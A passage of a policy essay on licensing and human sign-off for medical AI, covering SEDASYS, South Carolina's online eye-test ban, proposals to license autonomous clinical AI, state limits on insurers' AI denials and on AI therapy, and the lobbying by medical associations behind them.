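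The anesthesiologists behaved as Stigler would have predicted, but their opposition explains only part of what happened. A panel of specialists backed the machine, the trial revealed a hazard, and most hospitals that could have bought it didn't. The opposition may also have done some indirect damage. The NSF analysts describe the one-way dosing as a safety measure the company added to win approval, so a less contested review might have produced a machine that was more useful or more dangerous.

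### South Carolina's law against online eye tests

Opternative, a Chicago company now called Visibly, offered a free at-home eye test. People stood ten feet from a computer screen and answered questions by voice or phone. For $35, an optometrist or ophthalmologist licensed in the customer's state would review the results and decide whether to prescribe glasses or contact lenses, according to the South Carolina Supreme Court's opinion in *Opternative, Inc. v. South Carolina Board of Medical Examiners*, available on FindLaw. The service therefore already included human sign-off.

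South Carolina's optometrists' association lobbied for a 2016 law that goes further than a sign-off rule by barring eye doctors from basing a prescription solely on an automated test, including one on a phone. Doctors who break the law can face professional discipline, and the online eye-test company Opternative left the state when doctors would no longer sign its prescriptions. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed the bill, objecting that it would "stifle competition for the benefit of a single industry". Three days later the legislature overrode the veto by 98 votes to 1 in the House and 39 to 3 in the Senate. Optometrists have also won bans in Georgia, Michigan, Maine and Nebraska, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *FDA Approves Online Vision Exam Technology*. Indiana passed a ban and repealed it in 2020.

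The health argument for the law, that the signer should see the patient, is also the best argument for human sign-off in general. An eye examination can reveal glaucoma or diabetes before the patient notices anything, and a badly fitting contact lens can scar the eye without causing symptoms. The online test detects none of this. A trial judge accepted the argument in the Richland County Court of Common Pleas' *Order Granting Summary Judgment to Defendant-Intervenor* (2024), and the state supreme court unanimously agreed in January 2026.

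However, the courts applied a test that was easy for the law to pass, because the company had to disprove every conceivable justification for it. The justices acknowledged that the expert statements in favor of the law also contained information supporting the opposite conclusion. They decided that legislators could reasonably have believed the law would protect people's health, which could be true even if the law did little for anyone's eyes.

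Ophthalmologists are more useful witnesses because they are physicians trained to judge the risk. Their national academy takes no position on whether doctors should use online tests but opposes the bans that optometrists have sought. In *SC Supreme Court upholds ban of online eye exams for glasses* (Holdman, 2026), Kurt Heitman, an ophthalmologist in Greenville, said that young, healthy people with glasses don't need an office visit every year and asked how anyone could oppose better access except to protect revenue. The company's lawyer argued that optometrists need people in the office to sell them glasses, which the chairman of the optometrists' association denied. Physicians were divided, however. The South Carolina Medical Association supported the law, according to the American Optometric Association's *Patient Victory in South Carolina Decision To Dismiss Baseless Opternative Lawsuit*.

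According to KevinMD's *How South Carolina's eye care laws are blocking telemedicine innovation* (2024), an article by Opternative's own lawyers, the optometrists' association later prepared a slide for its counterparts in other states that showed the company's name crossed out in red. The slide suggests that the association had a particular competitor in mind, but it could also have been celebrating the removal of a product it thought was dangerous.

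There were good reasons to doubt this product. In April 2016, shortly before the law passed, the American Optometric Association complained to the FDA that the company was selling the test without clearance, as the association's *AOA Public Health Advisory* recounts. The FDA told the company in 2017 that it needed clearance, and a recall followed in 2019, Lovett reported for MobiHealthNews. Visibly later paid $500,000 to settle an eleven-state investigation into its marketing, including a claim that the test was as accurate as an in-person exam, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Settlement Prevents Visibly From Misrepresenting Safety or Effectiveness of Vision Tests*. The optometrists had a financial interest in complaining, but they were right that the company lacked clearance.

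In August 2022 the FDA cleared a Visibly online test for people aged 22 to 40. AOP's *FDA gives approval to online visual acuity test* (2022) reported that the clearance covers how sharply someone sees, and that the agency stressed the test doesn't replace an eye health exam. This changed nothing in South Carolina, where the law applies however accurate a test is. Legislators could have addressed worries about unproven technology by requiring FDA clearance, and worries about missed disease by requiring a full exam every few years and allowing online renewals in between. About two weeks after overriding the veto, they passed a telemedicine law that lets doctors treat patients remotely in many other situations. Health concerns explain why the state would restrict online eye tests, but not why it chose such a broad restriction. This makes the South Carolina law much better evidence of protectionism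 than the failure of Sedasys.

### The challengers' interests

Companies that want looser rules also have money at stake. With SEDASYS, Johnson & Johnson was entering a US market of 15 million procedures a year, according to Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine*. At $150 per procedure, that market would be worth up to $2.25 billion a year. Visibly's lawyers accused optometrists of defending an in-office sales pitch, while Visibly used its eye test to bring customers to Next Day Contacts, an online contact-lens retailer that it owned and that linked to the test.

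Investors also help write the proposals. Joe Lonsdale, a venture capitalist whose firm 8VC backs health-care and technology companies, founded the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes a model state law for licensing AI systems. The institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would require a two-thirds board vote for new restrictions on AI, as a safeguard against protectionism. It would also direct state insurance regulators to create a way for private insurers to pay for licensed AI services, and would limit some damages against companies during a trial period. The institute says in its summary that the act would "give investors the certainty they need to deploy capital here".

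Paying for AI services could help patients who can't get an appointment. The limit on damages is harder to defend as a benefit to patients, because it moves part of the cost of a mistake from the company to the injured patient. Patients who will be injured are as scattered as the clients who pay for an unnecessary signature, and most don't yet know they will be injured.

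## The case for licensing AI systems themselves

The Cicero Institute's act rests on the idea that a state can license an AI system's work much as it licenses a doctor's. The system itself would be tested, as midwives were under the early midwifery laws. People can hold this view without believing that AI is good enough today, as long as they believe that someone can determine whether it is and that the law should let a system that passes act alone.

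In some ways, an AI system is easier to test than a person. An examiner can give it 10,000 cases overnight, repeat them a week later, and expect every copy of it to perform about equally well. Physicians, by contrast, take their licensing exams near the start of careers that can last forty years.

Supporters also argue that only autonomous AI can relieve the shortage of doctors. Alon Bergman, a health policy researcher, told Penn LDI, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI tools can help the existing workforce handle only so many more cases, because each one still needs a clinician, and so can't make up for a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians. But that depends on how quickly physicians can properly review a case. If review takes a sixth of the time that handling the case does, the same physicians could cover six times as many. Bergman's co-author Zeke Emanuel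 doubts that human review improves outcomes.

The FDA already tests some medical AI as devices. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, noted that the agency had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. Software that classifies lung lesions has one manufacturer, and because it has one job, the FDA can compare its answers with known diagnoses. A generative model, by contrast, can answer questions in any specialty. Responsibility to the regulator is also unclear when one company built the model, another adapted it and others supply its plug-ins. The FDA has nevertheless defended its device system against a petition to change it for newer AI, according to *The FDA's AI Double-Talk* (2026), a RealClearHealth opinion article critical of the agency.

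### Three designs for a license

Eric Bressman and co-authors modeled their proposal on a physician's career. An AI system would pass "AI national board examinations" and then work under supervision in accredited health systems, a stage they call a "residency". Its license would list what it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would then decide which of those functions to allow, as hospitals do for surgeons.

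In *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (*JAMA*, April 2026), Bergman, Robert Wachter and Emanuel endorsed licensing for AI systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman gave the example of a rural health center that has lost most or all of its physicians. A licensed system there might take patient histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician, and it would hand serious cases to a human.

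The Cicero Institute would license the company that runs the AI.

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gets the license | An AI system, for listed functions and patients | An AI system, for a defined scope in one setting | A company, for a class of service and a level of autonomy |
| Who tests | Ideally a new federal board, with accredited health systems running the pilots | A new federal office, with clinicians reviewing cases on site | A state licensing official, who may accept outside accreditation |
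| Standard | Set competencies for each function | At least the median human score on licensing exams, then adequate performance in the clinic | At least the performance of a reasonably prudent human provider in the same specialty |
| Supervision | A supervised pilot, then oversight that varies by function | Human review of a set number of cases, then monitoring | A provisional license, normally for two years, with limits the official chooses |
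| How the license is lost | The board suspends or revokes it; a hospital can also switch the system off | It expires after one or two years unless renewed | The official suspends or revokes it, including when performance declines |

The academic designs divide power between the federal government and the states differently. According to Penn LDI's summary, Bressman and co-authors suggest that the FDA could keep testing products before sale, so that developers don't have to apply to 50 states, while state medical boards handle discipline. Bergman's team wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the Department of Health and Human Services, funded by fees from developers. Its certificates would bind the states, which would still control scope of practice and supervision. A state could then accept that a system is competent and still require a physician's signature on everything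 it produces, so the fight over protectionism would continue in state legislatures.

In a reply in the same journal as Bressman's article, Rittenberg and colleagues (2025) found the comparison with nurse practitioners and physician assistants useful. Generative models can make humanlike mistakes, such as lapses in judgment, and the rules for these professions already require more supervision for some tasks than for others. But Rittenberg and colleagues thought the proposal left critical details unresolved.

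### How the Cicero Institute's act would work

The Cicero Institute's version 2.0, dated August 17, 2026, sets out the license in enough detail for a legislature to adopt. A company applying for the license would need malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000 and, if its AI carries out clinical decisions, a physician as medical director. At the highest level of autonomy, the AI could diagnose, treat and prescribe without a human involved in each case, but it could not prescribe controlled substances.

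The state's licensing official has 30 days to tell a company that its application is incomplete. If the official says nothing, the application counts as complete. The official then has 90 days to decide, or 120 if the company's data collection needs a full research ethics review. If the official misses that deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional license once it swears, under penalty of perjury, that it meets the minimum requirements for insurance, bonding, safety and reporting. This license lasts 90 days or until the official decides, whichever comes first. A system that treats 1,000 patients a day could treat 90,000 people in that time without any official having judged the evidence for it.

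An ordinary provisional license runs for at least two years, though a company that clearly meets the benchmarks can ask to graduate early. To graduate, a company must show that its AI performs at least as well as the human benchmark. Until then, the official can restrict the service to certain counties or conditions, cap the number of patients, or require physicians to confirm a set number of decisions.

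However, the limits on place and patient numbers don't apply to consenting patients whom a physician certifies as having high need. These include people who live in areas short of health professionals, have several chronic conditions or can't see a suitable clinician in time. They have the most to gain from a new service, but many of them are also the patients an unproven system could hurt most, so exempting them may make the cap much less effective.

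Later restrictions would be hard to pass. The governor appoints a nine-member advisory board with four licensed health-care providers, one member of the public and four people with expertise in fields such as health technology, ethics or patient safety. A rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do, or creates a major new barrier to entry, needs two-thirds of the board, or six votes. The four experts could block a restriction that every clinician and the public member supported. The official must also show substantial evidence of a safety risk and choose the least restrictive remedy. Loosening a rule requires none of this. The two-thirds requirement protects AI companies from a board captured by physicians, but it also lets any four members friendly to a company block a new restriction. The official can still suspend a single company's license without a two-thirds vote.

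The act also stops other licensing boards from restricting how their license holders use licensed AI. The Cicero Institute's summary for legislators says the provisional period "allows the Medical Board to verify safety data". But under the act, the licensing official verifies the data, and the medical board has no authority over the AI company.

The damages cap covers noneconomic losses such as pain and suffering, and each state would set the amount. It applies to companies in the trial program that substantially comply with the act, unless they are grossly negligent, reckless or guilty of willful misconduct. Patients could still recover all their medical costs and lost wages. Before treating anyone, a company with a provisional license for fully autonomous AI would have to disclose that the cap may apply.

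One class of license is for services that don't rely on FDA clearance. In *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026), a memo for an earlier version of the act, the institute told startups they could deploy their systems "without waiting for multi-year federal device clearances". That promise is doubtful, because the act doesn't authorize anything that federal law expressly prohibits. If the FDA decided that a company's software was a medical device, a state license probably wouldn't protect the company.

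Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). The Iowa bill would have created the same license for companies. The institute posted version 2.1 in September, and by Nonalgorithmic's account it includes the same 90-day deadline, automatic license, two-thirds vote and damages cap. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model laws among mostly conservative state legislators, has also posted a draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. Drafts become official policy only if the council's board approves them.

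### Permission for a function instead of a provider

The AMA's framework of October 13 also uses the word "licensure", but a footnote quoted by Nonalgorithmic defines it as permission to work in a defined clinical capacity, "not licensure to practice medicine". The framework's four questions cover which tasks an AI agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable, according to *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026). A later AMA brief on liability addresses accountability.

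Under this approach, a system might get permission to adjust insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes, but would need separate evidence to treat their blood pressure. A regulator can count wrong insulin doses much more easily than it can measure general medical skill. But patients often have several problems at once, and a system permitted to treat only one could miss how they interact. The Cicero act is more flexible, because it lets a licensed company perform any task that fits its license and the specifications for which the model was validated.

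AMA members disagree about how strongly to respond to the licensing of AI. A resolution submitted to the AMA in March asked for model legislation that would stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers". The federation's guidance could encourage states to grant such licenses. In June, the AMA's delegates took the milder step of asking the association to study the licensing of autonomous AI, according to Awesome Capital's *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026).

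A much shorter proposal in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), would let an AI system count as a prescriber under federal drug law if the state authorizes it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized it. Bressman and colleagues read the bill as permitting AI to prescribe without human sign-off. The bill sets no exam or period of supervision, so each state would have to decide what a system must do to gain authorization and how it could lose it. H.R. 238 is stricter than the Cicero act on one point, because a state license alone would not be enough to prescribe.

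### Whether a passed exam predicts good care

Bergman's team would require a score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant specialty exams. In 2023, GPT-4 beat the exam's passing score by more than 20 points, as Harsha Nori and colleagues reported in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*. Today's best models are far stronger, so the exam would probably exclude few serious applicants.

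The exam also measures less in an AI system than in a person, because its designers could assume that a medical student can notice when a patient is confused and will ask again. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in less than 35 percent, no better than people who used whatever other sources they liked. Users left out important facts and sometimes ignored good suggestions. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a written exam wouldn't show whether they do.

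Software can also perform worse on a hospital's patients than on its developer's data. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system sold by a large medical records software company. The company had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan in 2021, it scored 0.63 and missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. DiMe's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a review prepared for the AMA's meeting on the physician's role, also finds that specialist-level results on defined tasks don't consistently hold up in practice.

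Regulators therefore have to rely mainly on the supervised period, which must be long enough to reveal rare errors. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 percent confident that a system makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one case in 1,000. Reviewers would have to check about 3,000 cases and find no such mistake. At three minutes each, that takes 150 hours, far less than reviewing every case forever. But many good systems would also fail this test. A system that makes a dangerous mistake only once in 5,000 cases would have about a 45 percent chance of making at least one during the 3,000. To pass such systems reliably, the regulator would have to check many more cases or accept a less certain result.

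Who writes the exam matters as much as what it tests. Bergman's team would draw on the organizations that accredit residency programs and hospitals, and on the specialty boards. These organizations know how to judge clinical work, but many of their leaders are physicians, who would be writing the exam for a competitor. The Cicero act leaves the benchmarks to one state official, who may align them with federal ones or rely on an outside accreditor. The official would have to turn the legal idea of a "reasonably prudent" provider into numbers, such as error rates. The act allows separate results for different groups of patients but doesn't require them, so a system could pass on average while doing badly for, say, children. Bressman told Penn LDI that states should set clear standards "rather than letting model developers set the terms".

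### What happens when the model changes

A physician's abilities change slowly, but a company can replace its AI model overnight, and the new version may be better on average but worse at something the old one did well. Bressman and co-authors propose retesting AI systems every year with updated exams, and Bergman's team proposes renewing licenses every year or two. A company that updates its model monthly could release a dozen versions between annual exams.

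Testing every version as if it were new would solve this but could make the supervised period endless. If a clinic's AI sees 50 patients per working day, it needs nearly three months to reach 3,000 cases. A company that updated its model every two months would have to start again before finishing. Regulators could require a full trial only for major changes and rerun a fixed set of cases for minor ones, but someone would have to decide which changes are major. The FDA already approves some planned device changes in advance, which works best when the maker can predict what will change.

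The Cicero act requires annual performance reports but doesn't require a new test for each version. Companies must also keep an unalterable record of each version for two years, so that an auditor can replay the logic behind a patient's treatment. But this requirement exempts parts the company can't access, and the act gives general-purpose language models from outside suppliers as an example. If a startup builds its service on another company's model, the exempt part may have produced the treatment decision. The supplier could also change that model for dozens of licensed companies at once.

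Taking a license away would be harder than the proposals suggest. When a board suspends a physician, other physicians can usually see the patients. If a regulator suspended an AI system that treats a million people, all of them would need care elsewhere on the same day. In Bergman's rural clinic there may be nobody to provide it. The Cicero act makes companies plan for closure and transfer patient data within 72 hours, but patients would still need a clinician. Regulators may hesitate to suspend a system that so many people depend on, especially if it is still better than no care.

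### The next incumbents

AI companies are already lobbying federal officials for a single national licensing pathway, according to Global Relay's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*. They argue that state-by-state approval slows innovation. One application would cost less than fifty, which would benefit small companies most.

But any serious license has fixed costs that favor large companies. Suppose exams, supervised trials, insurance and reporting cost $3 million a year. A company with a million visits a year would pay $3 per visit, and a company with 10,000 would pay $300. Under Bressman's design, a developer would also need an accredited health system willing to host its pilot, and those systems might prefer established suppliers. Once a few companies had licenses, they would have the same reason as members of any licensed profession to ask for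 a harder exam, which is to limit competition.

The Cicero act would reduce some of these barriers. A state would have to accept a company's license from another state unless the other state's rules were materially less protective or its license allowed less autonomy. Companies could then apply first wherever approval was easiest. The two-thirds vote would also make it harder for licensed companies to shut out newcomers by raising the standard. But the state would need the same vote to raise the standard because AI had improved and patients could reasonably expect better.

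## Medicine: what the rules require and who shaped them

The bills to license AI systems have stalled so far, but states have passed dozens of other laws on AI in health care. The laws on human sign-off bar doctors, insurers and therapists from leaving certain tasks to AI.

State legislators introduced more than 100 health AI bills in 2024 and passed about 20, mostly to create task forces or govern the states' own use of AI, according to Henry's *How the AMA is fighting—and winning—for physicians at the state level*. By mid-October 2025, they had introduced more than 250 bills that year in 47 states, and 33 had become law in 21 states, according to Axios' *States take the lead policing AI in health care*. They introduced even more in the first half of 2026, and about as many had become law by the end of July.

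Eight of the 2026 laws regulate chatbots, seven regulate AI in clinical care and six regulate insurers, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). None of the roughly 20 bills on liability for harm from AI had passed by the summer, so states have been more willing to specify who must check an AI system's work than who is liable if the check fails.

### Duties on doctors

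Medical boards' common starting point is a nonbinding policy from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). The policy originated in a symposium that the federation held with a law firm in 2019. A task force formed afterwards concluded that AI should be considered a tool for medical practice, and the federation's ethics committee later based the policy on that conclusion. Nine of the committee's eleven members were physicians, eight of them from state boards, and none was listed as representing an AI developer. Delegates from the member boards adopted the policy in April 2024 (FSMB, 2024).

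If AI is a tool, the person using it has to answer for the result. The policy makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm that follows. Boards should examine a physician's conduct more closely as the tool takes on more of the physician's work, so using software that suggests a diagnosis calls for more scrutiny than using software that books appointments.

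A physician who follows an AI recommendation must be able to explain why. Following it only because the AI recommended it may fall below the standard of care, the level of skill and caution the law expects of a professional, even if the patient does well. A physician who does not follow the recommendation must record the reason, which should generally be that following it would not have met the standard of care.

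The second duty is harder to meet. If an AI system recommends a scan for a patient with headaches, a physician who agrees can cite the patient's age and symptoms, but one who disagrees has to argue that ordering the scan would have been poor care, when it may only have been unnecessary. The easiest way to comply is to agree with the AI system, although the policy warns that over-reliance on AI can lead to misdiagnosis and loss of skill.

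Physicians must also offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how the AI reached its answer, even when the algorithm is too complex for anyone to follow step by step. For today's language models, that interpretation will often be a guess. A physician can explain why a recommendation suits the patient without knowing how the model produced it, and a board can judge that explanation much more easily than an interpretation of how the model works.

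Under the policy, physicians must also check records that AI drafts. Boards already discipline physicians for bad records, the basis for 6 percent of disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019. Texas turned a similar duty into law in 2025. According to the AMA's *State Legislative Activity* (2025), Senate Bill 1188 allows practitioners to use AI to help with diagnosis and treatment if they tell their patients, stay within the scope of their license and review every record created with AI. The review must be consistent with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, so the board has a large say in how thorough the review must be.

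Texas has set more specific rules for behavior analysts, whose clients include people with autism. According to Manatt Health, they must personally verify that AI-generated treatment material is accurate and based on evidence, and record in the client's file that they did so. If the AI suggests a restrictive or punishment-based procedure, they must also consider whether something less intrusive would work. These requirements specify what to look for, rather than only requiring a review.

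Georgia considered a broader rule for doctors but didn't adopt it. House Bill 887 would have barred health-care decisions based solely on AI and required review by someone with authority to override the system, according to Manatt's *Georgia Proposes a Bill to Regulate Physician and Insurer AI Use*. It would also have required the state medical board to write policies on the matter. The bill had one sponsor, a Democrat, and died in committee in 2024, according to LegiScan's *GA HB887* (2024). It would have restricted insurers as well, and in 2026 Georgia did pass a law against insurers' denying coverage by AI alone, but it has not enacted the restrictions on doctors.

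Physicians' associations and licensing bodies disagree about how much responsibility doctors should bear when they use AI. In 2026 the Washington Medical Commission, which licenses physicians in that state, proposed a policy under which AI may not diagnose, treat or prescribe on its own. The American Medical Association (AMA) praised that part and backed a separate statement that AI can't hold a medical license. But it objected to making physicians fully responsible for harm from an AI tool even when the tool failed or an employer required its use. Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, warned that physicians facing full responsibility for flaws they couldn't have known about would use AI as little as possible.

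Whyte's objection is reasonable, since a physician can't inspect a model for hidden faults. But it also weakens one of the main arguments for sign-off, that a named human is responsible for the result. If responsibility moves to the developer whenever the software was at fault, the physician's signature guarantees less than patients may assume. The AMA would assign responsibility to whoever is best placed to know about a risk and prevent it. Physicians would still be responsible for careless review, but a patient would first have to find out which failure caused the harm.

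### Limits on insurers

Many insurers require doctors to get their approval, called prior authorization, before providing a treatment. In June 2023 the AMA called for insurers to have a human examine a patient's records before refusing care, Healio (2023) reported. In 2024 California became the first state to put such a limit on AI into law, with Senate Bill 1120.

Under that law, an AI tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician, or another health professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues in the case, may do so. According to the AMA (2024), insurers can still use AI in their reviews, but the tool must not discriminate or replace a provider's individual decision, and regulators must be able to audit it. The California Medical Association sponsored the bill, which in California means promoting it as an outside group. It later sponsored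 the ban on AI products that pose as licensed clinicians.

Other states followed, with wording that differs in important ways.

| State and year | Limit on the insurer |
|---|---|
| California, 2024 | Only a physician or other competent professional may deny, delay or modify care on medical necessity |
| Arizona, 2025 | The medical director must individually review each medical-necessity denial |
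| Maryland, 2025 | AI may not replace a provider's judgment, and insurers must report whether they used it in adverse decisions |
| Nebraska, 2025 | AI may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care |
| Texas, 2025 | An automated system may not make an adverse decision, "wholly or partly" |
| Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota, 2026 | No denial by AI alone without human review |

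If an insurer's software marks 500 requests for refusal and a doctor approves the whole list at once, the insurer could argue in Nebraska that AI wasn't the "sole basis" for the refusals. In Arizona the doctor would have broken the law, because the medical director must use independent judgment on each case. Arizona's earlier drafts focused on AI, but the final law applies whether or not the insurer used it. That is probably the better design, since a patient wrongly refused by a hurried doctor is no better off than one wrongly refused by software. The protection still depends on how long the doctor spends on each case.

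Texas has the strictest wording, but it allows AI for administrative support and fraud detection. The state's insurance commissioner can inspect the tools. Lawyers could still dispute whether software that only flags a request for closer review has "partly" made the decision to refuse it.

Physicians didn't get everything they asked for. The AMA wanted the reviewer to be a physician licensed in the same state and working in the specialty that usually treats the condition. It also wanted the patient's own doctor to have a chance to discuss the case first. California requires only that the reviewer be a competent professional. Consumer advocates, who earn nothing from reviewing claims, have also pressed for limits. Public Citizen's *Model State Law Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence* would require insurers' tools to take account of each patient's medical history.

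The newest laws on insurers look more like a dispute over payment. Insurers sometimes "downcode" a claim, which means paying for a cheaper service than the one the doctor billed. Manatt Health reported that in 2026 Indiana and Illinois became the first states to restrict insurers from using AI to downcode claims without a physician's oversight. Downcoding costs the doctor money, but the patient has usually already had the treatment.

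Doctors can also use AI to raise bills. Indiana requires a human to review claims that providers prepare with AI, but the reviewer can be anyone involved in preparing the claim, such as a billing clerk. An insurer needs a physician's oversight to downcode a claim and pay less. Some difference is arguably justified, because downcoding overrides a clinician's account of what happened, but inflated claims also cost patients money through higher premiums. A North Carolina bill against AI designed to inflate claims was still pending in the summer.

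### Bans on AI therapy

Illinois passed the best-known ban in August 2025. The Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids anyone to offer therapy, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Those professionals may not let AI make therapeutic decisions by itself, communicate with clients as a therapist would, or detect emotions or mental states. AI may draft treatment plans and recommendations only if a licensed professional reviews and approves them.

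Therapists can still use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping notes and tracking a client's progress. If they record or transcribe a session, they need the client's written consent to use AI for these tasks. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers supported the act. Its members provide therapy, so they stood to gain if clients couldn't turn to a cheaper chatbot. They also treat people whom a bad chatbot could harm. Axios reported that many of the chatbot bills were a response to findings that such products were unsafe for mental health support, especially for teenagers.

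The act doesn't apply to physicians, as the AMA noted in its summary, so a psychiatrist may be free to use AI in ways that a psychologist may not. The therapist's degree seems irrelevant to the risks of software counseling a distressed person, so the exemption probably results from states licensing physicians and therapists under separate laws.

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as of November 2026. Their laws vary in strictness. Nevada allows therapists to use AI only for administrative tasks and requires them to check its output. Colorado and Maine follow Illinois more closely, and Colorado also forbids insurers to pay for psychotherapy performed by AI. Vermont lets mental health professionals prescribe or recommend software that qualifies as a medical device, which could include a chatbot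 that has passed federal review.

Utah instead passed a law in 2025 that lets companies offer mental health chatbots if they tell users they are talking to AI, protect their personal information and follow limits on advertising. A company that meets certain requirements also gains a defense if someone sues. This approach relies on users to judge whether a chatbot is good enough, which supporters of licensing think clients can't do.

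California's Senate Bill 903 shows how professional associations can help such a ban spread. The bill takes its title and many of its provisions from the Illinois act. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the sponsors as the state's psychological association, its association of marriage and family therapists and a behavioral health association. The board licenses several kinds of therapists, and its staff recommended supporting the bill if legislators amended it.

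The therapists' associations secured a provision that resembles what the AMA wants in Washington. An employer that requires or authorizes an AI tool must make sure its use complies with the law, but if a therapist picks the tool, the therapist is responsible for compliance. In both cases, the therapist must use the tool in a clinically appropriate way.

The board's analysis also shows that a therapy board may be able to do little about chatbots. The few complaints about AI it had received over the past year all involved license holders: one used AI for notes against a client's wishes, another pasted a client's identifying information into an AI tool, and a third used AI to guide a session. Chatbot users may be just as unhappy but not know that a board exists, so the complaints are weak evidence of whether chatbots or therapists' use of AI does more harm.

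The staff expected about 150 more complaints a year about license holders and asked for one half-time analyst. They couldn't estimate the work of pursuing chatbot companies. Enforcing a ban on AI therapy requires finding the offending products and taking their makers to court. If a chatbot offers counseling without naming a profession, it also isn't clear whether the case belongs to the staff's own board or to the boards for physicians, psychologists or nurses.

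### How associations work on legislatures

The AMA runs a legal and lobbying office, the Advocacy Resource Center, that works with medical societies in every state. Its lawyers draft bills, testify and track legislation. The AMA claims 223 wins for the office in 2025 and says that others used its model legislation more than 40 times. It says a Nebraska law on prior authorization drew partly on its model bill. That law contains the state's limit on insurers' use of AI, although the AMA's account doesn't show that the AI clause came from the model. The AMA's *Model bill ensuring transparency in prior authorization* (2014) predates the current debate, but the AMA last updated it in 2025.

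State medical associations also shape the AMA's positions. The Texas Medical Association adopted a policy on AI and asked its delegates to take it to the AMA, Pierce reported. The AMA then agreed to lobby for laws under which AI tools for diagnosis, prescribing and similar tasks would have to work within a physician-led team and at the treating physician's direction. One state association's position can thus become the starting point for lobbying in the other 49 states.

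The AMA also seeks to influence the people who write model laws for legislators. In July 2025 it gave the National Council of Insurance Legislators, whose members sit on state insurance committees, a marked-up copy of the council's draft act on prior authorization. It asked for better-qualified reviewers and faster responses, according to AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2025). The October draft shortened the response times and extended approvals to 12 months, and the AMA (2025) called it "strong and balanced". Other groups may have wanted the same changes, but the sequence shows that physicians helped shape the text before any state voted on it. Insurers had more success delaying model laws than writing them. When the council discussed a separate model law on AI and claims, insurers urged it not to draft one yet, while the AMA spoke in favor of limits.

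The AMA's claimed wins probably overstate its influence, because the AMA decides what counts as a win and many of them are bills that failed. It says it helped defeat more than 95 bills in 2025 that would have let nurses, pharmacists and other professionals do more without physicians. But most state bills fail anyway, as most of the health AI bills did. Measuring the AMA's influence would require knowing how many of those bills would have passed without its opposition.

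The associations are also still more concerned with scope of practice than with AI. In a survey of 64 medical societies on their plans for 2026, 89 percent named scope of practice as a top priority, while AI was listed further down under "other hot topics", according to the AMA's *Medicine's 2026 state policy priorities*. Physicians have spent years persuading legislators that other clinicians shouldn't practice without them, and the AMA has awarded $5 million in grants to support this effort. If autonomous AI becomes a serious competitor, physicians will already have the lawyers, money and arguments to oppose it.

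### Pressure from Washington

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order has so far changed little for medicine. Manatt Health found that by the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department hadn't published a review of burdensome state laws due in March, and the task force had acted once. The task force joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a broad Colorado law on AI and discrimination. A court paused enforcement of that law in April, and in May the legislature replaced it with a narrower one that exempts many health-care providers from most of its requirements. The narrower law is hard to credit to the order alone, because Colorado's governor had been asking for changes since signing the original in 2024. Meanwhile, states kept passing limits on insurers and therapists. A draft bill in Congress would block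 state laws on AI model development for three years, but not laws on how the models are used.

Federal payment policy may do more to reduce human review. A Medicare program that started in July 2026 pays $180 to $360 per patient per year for technology-supported care of chronic conditions, well below market rates. Manatt Health expects participants to rely heavily on AI to make the program profitable. No rule forbids them to have a physician check everything, but the payments may be too low to cover it.

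### AI that works without a physician

The FSMB's 2024 policy works only if there is a physician to hold responsible. The federation anticipated this gap and advised boards to examine whether their legal definitions of medical practice would cover care from providers "human or otherwise". Two years later, it formed a workgroup to address the gap. The group will focus on AI that performs clinical functions "with limited or no direct physician supervision", according to FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup* (2026).

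Its members are to write a report with recommendations, model guidelines or both. They will review the evidence on safety, services sold directly to patients, AI inside hospital systems and the sandboxes that some states have created. They are also to identify good practice on consent, documentation, physicians' oversight duties and "applicable standards of care for AI tools". The last item departs from the 2024 policy, which applied the standard of care only to the physician. If the tool has its own standard, a board could find that the AI performed badly even though no doctor did anything wrong, but the board would still need a statute that let it act on the finding.

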